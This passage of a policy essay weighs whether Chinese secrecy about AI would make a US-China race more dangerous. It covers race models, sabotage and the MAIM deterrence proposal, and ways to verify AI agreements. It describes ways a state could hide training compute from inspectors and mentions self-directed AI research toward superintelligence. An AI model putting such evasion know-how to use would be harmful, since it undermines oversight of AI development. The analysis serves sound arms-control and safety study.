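The paper suggests that races become more decisive as a technology matures. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that funding the work would produce a bomb. Chinese secrecy would make the AI race more dangerous if the technology is still at an early or uncertain stage. But if a lead of a few weeks could soon decide the outcome, secrecy might reduce the danger by hiding how close the two sides were.

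The race also becomes riskier if the loser's systems can cause a disaster. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions, but the other's carelessness can still ruin both, so each has less reason to be careful. This fits AI well because both countries would be testing powerful systems for years, whoever was ahead.

Other work suggests that a laggard's behavior matters most. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or is in only a moderate rivalry, will not use a risky technology before it catches up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind led to less safe choices, though the experiment was very different from a government decision. If people respond to the belief that they are behind, that belief could be as dangerous when it is false as when it is true.

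*Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines whether competing companies will stop at all. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company would stop if the others did. But if they cannot reliably see whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each continues in the hope that another will give up first. Keeping capabilities secret might sometimes calm a race, but a decision to stop cannot influence rivals who do not know about it.

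### How well the models fit two states

Several assumptions in the race models fit the United States and China. There are two main competitors, a severe accident could hurt both, and precautions take time that could be spent getting ahead. Luck plays a part in research, as Emery-Xu and colleagues allow. Classification would also move the race toward the case where each side knows only its own capability.

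But in both models, the two sides are equally informed, so neither covers the situation in the going-dark argument. If China classified its work while American companies kept releasing AI models, Beijing would know roughly where both countries stood, and Washington would know only its own position.

The models also cannot test premise 4's claim about worst-case planning, because their players know the true range of possible capabilities and weigh each possibility by its likelihood. Real governments can misjudge the range, as American agencies did during the missile gap, and can give the worst case more weight than its probability justifies. The models therefore probably understate the danger of ignorance.

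The game-theory models also treat each state's capability as fixed, so a state cannot respond to fear with a crash program, such as doubling its budget or stealing a rival's AI model. The players choose once, never negotiate, and cannot attack each other. A single decision-maker sets each state's safety level, whereas in practice American companies choose their own testing schedules under pressure from customers, investors, and the government.

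### Attacking a program that may not exist

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines how hidden arming can cause a preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In the paper's model, war does not occur if a state can see its rival's military investments perfectly, because the rival knows that a dangerous buildup would bring an attack and so does not begin arming. If the investments are hard to detect, the rival may try to finish arming in secret, before others can stop it. Other states know this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

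A state might therefore attack a country that isn't arming at all. Debs and Monteiro find that this becomes more likely as preventive attacks become more effective. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

A rough calculation shows how suspicion and cost interact. Suppose that a hidden program would cost its rival 100 if it succeeded. An attack costs the attacker *C* and works with probability *w*. The attack is worthwhile if the chance that the program exists and will succeed is higher than

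C / (100 × w)

If an attack on Chinese data centers had a 50% chance of working and did more than half as much harm as it was meant to prevent, no amount of suspicion would justify it. China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the harm could be far greater than that. Iraq could not, so it is a poor guide to whether Washington would bomb a Chinese AI program.

Covert sabotage has a smaller downside for the attacker. If that downside were 5 and sabotage worked half the time, it would look worthwhile at any suspicion above 10 percent. In the earlier illustrative figures on silence as evidence, normal publication lowers an analyst's suspicion to 3 percent when laboratories are usually open. Under full classification, suspicion stays above 10 percent whether the laboratories publish or not, so sabotage would look worthwhile either way. Total secrecy could therefore expose China to attacks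 that openness would sometimes prevent.

Uncertainty can also restrain a state. *Peaceful Uncertainty* points out that most models of preventive war assume that states know how power will shift, although states have to estimate this from past and present strength. In a model that includes this uncertainty, wars still happen, but less often than the older models predict. A government that does not know whether China will overtake it has less reason to risk a war today. It might be less willing to wait if it suspected that China had already overtaken it in secret.

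### Deterrence that depends on observation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning the threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. The paper opposes an American crash program, partly because one would alarm China and invite this kind of response.

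States would have to see enough of each other's projects to know when to act. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter the use of AI systems to develop their own successors without human researchers. A satellite could photograph the building where this happened but could not show whether people or AI systems were doing the research.

Jason Ross Arnold develops this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Besides the limits of chip counts, Arnold points out that a breakthrough could come too quickly for a rival to detect and that the work might be spread over many laboratories. Spying to monitor a program also looks much like spying to copy it. Arnold describes two ways monitoring could fail. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence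 project and sabotage it. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

Other critics share the concern. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* disputes the common assumption that great powers will recognize when a rival is close to superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a project.

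Other objections would apply even if each side could see the other perfectly. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it has little reason to give up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

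Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that clear warnings, regular talks and inspections would make mistakes less likely. They expect self-directed AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also say an opaque race between heavily protected projects would invite "panic and uncontrolled escalation".

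This defense of the proposal is reasonable, but accepting it means granting much of premise 4. If China had already made its program secret, the United States would be tempted to sabotage it and would lack the information that was supposed to keep that temptation under control. The threat of sabotage would also give China a reason to hide its program. Arnold expects a state in this position to spread false information that makes its program look less advanced than it is.

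Hendrycks and Khoja would conclude that a rival had confirmed its hostile intentions if, despite earlier warnings and sabotage, it protected its project and refused both transparency and negotiation. That inference is risky for the reason Jervis gives. A government that expects sabotage will protect its laboratories whether it wants to dominate the world or only to avoid falling behind. Washington would repeat Acheson's mistake if it assumed that only an aggressor would hide.

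### When no rival model appears

Secrecy can also make a government complacent. Suppose China stops releasing models when the measured lag is 8 months, and American companies keep releasing theirs as before. The gap between the best public models then grows by a month every month, reaching 20 months after a year even if the secret Chinese program has kept pace. An official looking for a reason to cut a budget might not realize, as a careful analyst would, that the figure no longer measures the real lag.

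The United States made a mistake of this kind before Sputnik. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side knew that the other had a satellite program, but Washington underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower did not make speed a high priority. After Sputnik launched in October 1957, he made the delayed American program urgent. A first attempt failed that December, and an American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

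A country that does not know about a rival's program may not start racing against it, at least for a while. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had five more by 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that its rivals did not respond with programs of their own. By the same logic, American laboratories that saw no Chinese competitor might spend longer on safety tests. But the United States would also have less reason to prepare for what a secret Chinese model could do, for example by fixing software flaws the model might exploit.

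Officials can be complacent even when the evidence is public. Arnold cites a report in *The Cipher Brief* that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them, although DeepSeek had published much of the groundwork. Leaders can also underestimate a threat because they are trying hard to avoid needless alarm. Jervis argues that British leaders in the 1930s were so anxious not to provoke an insecure Germany that they mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances.

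Whether secrecy led to alarm or complacency would depend partly on what China hid. If every leading laboratory fell silent, American officials could imagine almost anything, as premise 4 describes. If only a core of the program were secret, the models that companies still released would keep estimates of Chinese capability within a narrow range. Planners would then rely for months or years on a lead they might not have before they found out about the stronger secret model.

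## Whether an agreement could be verified

Premise 5 of the going-dark argument is that secrecy would make it hard to check whether China was keeping an agreement on AI. How hard depends partly on what the agreement says. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that nobody would deploy a very large model until it had passed certain safety tests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job of checking a rule like this into four questions:

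- Did the country use its declared chips in the way it reported?
- Do the models, data and code it reported comply with the rule?
- Did it also use those chips for something it didn't report?
- Does it have other large collections of chips that it never declared?

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a false report about a known data center but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden one, a careful government would use a hidden one and face a 20 percent risk of being caught. Baker and colleagues consider only work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months. To check anything much smaller, inspectors would have to intrude on minor computing centers and even consumer machines.

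### The tradeoff between transparency and security

Inspectors could answer all four questions if they could go anywhere and read anything, but no government would let them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is the main reason that states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so would save them money. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side could exploit the information in a war or an arms race. In 1951, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets.

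Coe and Vaynman express the first requirement as a formula. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that the other side can offer for compliance, G is what the cheat gains from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. (Success also ends the deal, because the model assumes that a new weapon immediately becomes known.)

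Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring has to detect it at least 39 percent of the time. If faster progress raises that chance to 20 percent, the required detection rate rises to 94 percent. An agreement on AI would therefore need much better monitoring if a hidden project could reach its goal quickly.

The second requirement limits how much monitoring a country can safely allow. If the most it could allow would catch cheating 60 percent of the time, a deal would be possible in the slower case but not in the faster one.

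Countries also refuse inspections to hide their weaknesses. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed them because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and his security service even though he no longer had the weapons inspectors were looking for. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared the visits would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his behavior as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

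An inspector who examined what the chips in a classified AI cluster had been doing might see China's best training methods or the model weights themselves, and the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 would fit on an ordinary hard disk. An inspector who only walked around the building would learn how it got its power and how well it was guarded, which would help anyone planning sabotage. An inspection might also reveal that China had far fewer working chips than foreigners believed. Beijing could refuse access for any of these reasons without having broken the agreement, and Washington could mistake the refusal for evidence of cheating, as it did in Iraq.

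### Counting chips and finding sites

Chip accounting starts with a register of every advanced AI chip and its owner. Inspectors then follow random samples of chips from the factory until someone destroys them. Suppose China declared a million chips and had secretly moved 2 percent of them, or 20,000, to another site. If inspectors asked to see 149 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one would be missing is

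1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 95 percent

Inspectors can check a sample of chips with little effort, but they can ask to see only chips listed on a register. Smuggled chips would not be on it, nor would chips that a Chinese factory made without recording them. No such register existed in mid-2025, although Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many older chips retroactively. The method reveals where chips are and who owns them, which is less sensitive than what they compute. Classifying the program would make the method harder to use because the state would control the factories' records as well as the secret data centers, so foreigners would need access to both.

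Remote sensing can be used now without anyone's permission. Classification can't stop a satellite from photographing a large building or measuring its heat. But Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, because a determined government could disguise a site or divide the work among smaller ones. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. They also assume that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. All four assumptions might well hold for a mobilized Chinese program, so their conclusions are especially relevant here.

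On-site inspection is well established in nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras that reveal if they have been tampered with, and it checks buildings against their plans to rule out hidden rooms. The same methods would work at a declared data center. To find an undeclared one, inspectors would need a lead from satellite images, suppliers or informants.

Classification affects inspections more than it affects satellite surveillance, because the host has to let foreigners in. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centers away from military secrets, so that later inspections would expose fewer of those secrets. They also suggest research into data centers built in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine before an army moved them to an undisclosed place. These precautions would be easiest to take before a program began, but a government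 that wanted secrecy would have little reason to take them.

### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors who have found a cluster still need to know what it computed. Harack and colleagues propose a way to find out without seeing the secrets:

1. Equipment at the Chinese data center records the code, data and results of its work and turns the record into a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can work out the record from the string, and any change to the record would give a different string.
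2. The operator gives inspectors the string and keeps the record.
3. The operator later loads the record into a separate data center that both governments built and guard together. Computers there confirm that it matches the string.
4. The same computers run the agreed tests on the record and release only the result, such as a pass or a fail.

American officials could then learn whether a Chinese model complied without getting a copy of it. But a matching string proves only that nobody has altered the record since the operator committed to it. The record also has to be true and complete, and there are three main ways to check that.

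One way to verify an agreement is to use security features in AI chips that can sign a statement of what the chips ran. Nvidia, Huawei and others have built or announced versions of these features. They would give inspectors the most detailed information, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a government's attempts to defeat them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Washington would also be reluctant to rely on a Huawei chip, and Beijing on an Nvidia one. If the existing chips proved insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

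Another way is to attach network taps, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Analysts compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and install devices of this general kind in as little as several months, but they leave open how costly and difficult it would be to do so on a large scale. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips and that simpler ones would miss some of the traffic. Neither group could point to a tested system in July 2025.

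The third way is to measure the cluster from outside with power meters and other sensors. Inspectors estimate how much computing the chips did and compare it with the total the operator declared. They also rerun short, randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on trusted computers and check whether the results are about the same. This method's weakness is its margin of error. A cluster of 20,000 advanced chips can do about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the sensors were accurate to within 10 percent, the operator could hide about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice what DeepSeek's V3 took to train.

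A simpler form of workload analysis uses a cluster's power draw over time to judge whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. This reveals few secrets, so a security ministry might accept it more readily. It could help verify a temporary halt to all large training runs, but it could not show whether a particular run broke a rule about safety tests.

These methods could still be useful if the program were classified, since their designers had secret work in mind. The difficulty would be getting Chinese security officials to allow devices that foreigners had helped design next to the country's most secret computers. Those officials would reasonably suspect that the devices could also spy or cause damage. Both governments could inspect the designs and take apart random samples, but that would take time and a strong desire for an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International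 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes such a desire. That is reasonable for engineers, but it leaves out much of the problem that premise 5 raises.

### Asking the staff

Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology, so governments could set them up faster than most other verification methods. They rely on the fact that a secret is hard to keep when hundreds of people know it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out many builders, suppliers and maintenance workers.

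A whistleblower in China could not safely use the internet, so Baker and colleagues propose that the agreement require companies to send relevant employees regularly to an office the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a person who reported a violation would not stand out. Inspectors would ask only agreed questions, such as whether a declaration matched the employee's own work. They could also offer rewards or asylum.

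Chinese law would make it very difficult for inspectors to learn about a classified project by questioning its staff. Staff with access to secrets have signed secrecy pledges, and answering an inspector truthfully could be a crime unless the agreement created an exception and China wrote it into law. Even then, employees might not trust the exception to protect their families. A secret project would also employ fewer and more carefully chosen people, and their number could shrink further as AI systems take over more research and programming.

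National intelligence agencies would look for violations with or without China's consent, but their findings would be as uncertain as their other estimates of secret programs. Other governments would also have to decide whether to believe those findings, and an American accusation based on a secret source might not convince any of them.

### How often several sources would miss a violation

Several weak sources can be strong together. Suppose that five independent sources each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation in a year. The chance that all five miss it is

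0.7^5 ≈ 17 percent

Suppose there are five independent sources of evidence, each with a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation. All five would miss it about 17 percent of the time (0.7^5). If classification eliminated two of them, such as published research and staff interviews, the other three would all miss it about 34 percent of the time (0.7^3). The risk of missing a violation would double, but the remaining sources would still catch about two violations in three.

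Real sources are not fully independent, because the same precautions can defeat several of them. A security service that vets staff well will probably also protect their computers and prepare a good cover story for the building. Suppose China guards half of its secret projects so well that each source has a 10 percent chance of exposing them, and the other half so loosely that each source has a 50 percent chance. The average is still 30 percent, but the chance that all five sources miss a violation is now

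0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.5^5 ≈ 31 percent

Five sources that share a weakness are only slightly better at detecting a violation than three independent ones. Three sources that share a weakness all miss the same violation about 43 percent of the time.

Sources can also strengthen each other. Baker and colleagues point out that a government trying to fool sensors or hide a building needs extra engineers and contractors, any of whom might talk. Analysts could use a tip from one of them to choose which satellite images to examine. This helps less when a few loyal people do everything than when many organizations are involved.

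Detection could also come too late. If the chance of discovering a still-hidden violation is the same every day, an 83 percent chance of catching it within a year means only a 36 percent chance within 90 days. China could finish a large training run in that time and move the weights elsewhere.

More sources also bring more false alarms. If each of the five has a 5 percent chance of raising one in a year, the chance of at least one is 23 percent. If Washington thought there was a 10 percent chance that China was cheating, an alarm from any of the five should raise that estimate to only 29 percent. Baker and colleagues recommend that governments respond to ambiguous evidence in steps, first requesting an explanation and then moving to a focused investigation or a temporary pause at one data center. Even a request for an explanation would be awkward for a Chinese ministry running a classified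 program, because an honest answer might reveal the program's purpose.

### Soviet missiles

American and Soviet arms limits show that two hostile, secretive governments can sometimes verify an agreement with little cooperation. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the number of long-range missiles and bombers on both sides. American officials thought they would need inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. Some American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors in American factories either.

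By 1972 satellites had solved much of the problem. The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, included limits on missile silos and submarine launch tubes. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites made this possible, because each government could count launchers without entering the other's territory. Although the Soviet Union remained highly secretive, it and the United States also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

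SALT I limited only what satellites could count. It did not restrict the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States and the Soviet Union both went on to fit missiles with several. A treaty that limited only data centers or chips would have the same weakness, because laboratories could do more with the same hardware each year as their methods improved. Baker and colleagues accept this. They think verification can give governments time to prepare for new capabilities but probably can't keep those capabilities out of reach forever.

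Smaller missiles on trucks were harder to count from space. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, the United States at first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere". It dropped the demand after realizing that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American defense plants. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 instead allowed permanent monitoring at the gate of one missile factory in each country. At the Soviet plant, American inspectors used a sensor that could distinguish a banned missile from a similar permitted one without revealing the permitted missile's design. This is an encouraging precedent for testing AI models and releasing only a pass or a fail, although a dangerous model is much harder to define than a missile.

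Inspectors can also lose access. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* notes that the two countries later abandoned that treaty, and that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process. An AI agreement that relied on inspectors would need satellites and other independent sources in case the inspectors had to leave.

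### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no provision for inspections. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows research for peaceful and protective purposes. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but while the Soviet Union existed, it could veto any action there.

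The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons program. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprise, did much of the work. The whole program employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the dispute lasted for years. Western governments understood the program's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

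The Biopreparat case is strong evidence against relying on the size of a workforce to expose a secret. Biopreparat employed far more people than any AI laboratory would need, but no insider of Pasechnik's rank reached the West for about 15 years. Whistleblower programs with protected visits might have done better, but the Soviet government was never likely to accept them.

Even the discovery did not lead to inspections. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write that the United States turned down a routine inspection system, mainly to protect its own biodefense work. The tradeoff that Coe and Vaynman describe was again the obstacle, this time for the United States.

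Governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because, as Harack and colleagues note, the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. They would be much less willing to accept an unverified agreement on AI if they believed AI could decide a war. Satellites can count large data centers, as they can missile silos, but the work inside is hidden from them, much like the work in the laboratories of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. Outsiders could therefore verify an agreement on where China's chips are despite a good deal of secrecy, but to verify an agreement on what China does with them, they would need China to let in inspectors or their devices.

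The overlap with civilian work also makes verification harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to restrain a costly military competition without giving up a technology's civilian uses. China could dismantle missiles without harming its economy, but it would not give up the data centers that run its shopping and banking services.

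### Whether centralization would help

The best argument against this pessimism is that a mobilized program could be easier to verify than today's industry. The state would be responsible for everything the program did, so it could not blame a violation on a company, and it could order every laboratory to comply. Under a single hierarchy, negotiators would know who had the authority to make an agreement. There might also be fewer sites to watch. With 20 visits a year, inspectors could see each of five large clusters four times, but only about a tenth of the 207 Chinese AI data centers that Strider and SCSP located.

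Nuclear arms control gives this reply some support. Coe and Vaynman point out that governments can monitor the production of bomb fuel fairly easily because the plants are usually large and few. A ban on turning the fuel into weapons would be harder to verify, because that work is done on a smaller scale and could take place at many military bases.

But Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for a state when its military runs the sites and the government keeps most of its affairs secret. A private company that rents data center chips to many customers risks little by letting an inspector count them. If the army moved the country's best researchers, chips and models into one place, every inspection would put more of its secrets at risk. An enemy that learned how to disable a program's only cluster could destroy the whole program, rather than the tenth it could destroy by disabling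 one of ten clusters.

Centralization would also make the sources less independent. Today's Chinese laboratories compete for staff and customers, and their rivals, investors and suppliers have reasons to notice what they do. If one authority controlled the chip factories, data centers, laboratories and security service, it could give them all the same false story to tell.

Having fewer official sites would not rule out a secret one. Private companies would still own chips unless the state took them all, and a small classified team could work apart from the main program. Centralization would therefore help verification most if Beijing declared the program, including its sites, its chips and the officials in charge. Classifying the program would remove many of the benefits of having one responsible party, because those benefits depend on the declaration.

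China could also declare a program that had begun in secret. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed two years later that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors compared years of operating records with the remaining uranium and found nothing to suggest that South Africa was still hiding any. They succeeded because a new government policy gave them access to records, sites and people to question. AI inspectors would have a harder job even with that level of cooperation. Inspectors can measure the mass of uranium, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged and may leave no trace.

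### Agreements that need little verification

Harack and colleagues compare several kinds of agreement by how well governments could verify them in mid-2025 and after five years of serious work:

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of work? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
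| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The optimistic forecast for verification at data centers depends on governments installing equipment that they had barely begun to develop. If China started a classified program before the equipment was installed, only agreements that are easier to verify would be realistic.

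The easiest agreements to keep are those that neither side gains much by breaking. A channel for reporting AI accidents, like the one Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026, is useful even if each government reports only some incidents. A promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons is almost impossible to verify, but neither government has an obvious reason to give that control to a machine.

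It is easier for a country to prove that it did something than to prove that it did nothing else. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires certain work. Under such a rule, China could show that it had run an agreed safety test on a particular model without accounting for all its other chips. This would not rule out a more dangerous secret model, but foreign experts would learn how Chinese laboratories test for danger. A limit on the total number of chips would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to look for hidden clusters, but they would not need to know what any of the chips were doing.

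The two governments could also adapt SALT I's rule against concealment by announcing very large data centers in advance and promising not to disguise them. Satellites would show whether the declared buildings existed, and finding a large undeclared one would matter even if nobody knew what was inside.

Some critics would reject even these steps. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, and that meaningful arms control is impossible with rivals who do not share the American idea of stability. Coe and Vaynman's model partly answers this objection. If monitoring exposes cheating quickly enough, both sides need only prefer an agreement to an arms race, even if they don't trust each other or share aims. Trachtenberg could still be right that Beijing would not prefer an agreement, particularly if Chinese leaders thought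 they were about to win.

The governments could develop verification tools before they agreed on any limits. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the United States give this work to one of its national laboratories and consider collaborating with similar efforts abroad. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Their governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests in 1974 but had not ratified it, partly because the United States doubted that it could verify compliance. The treaty took effect in 1990, after the two governments added new monitoring rules.
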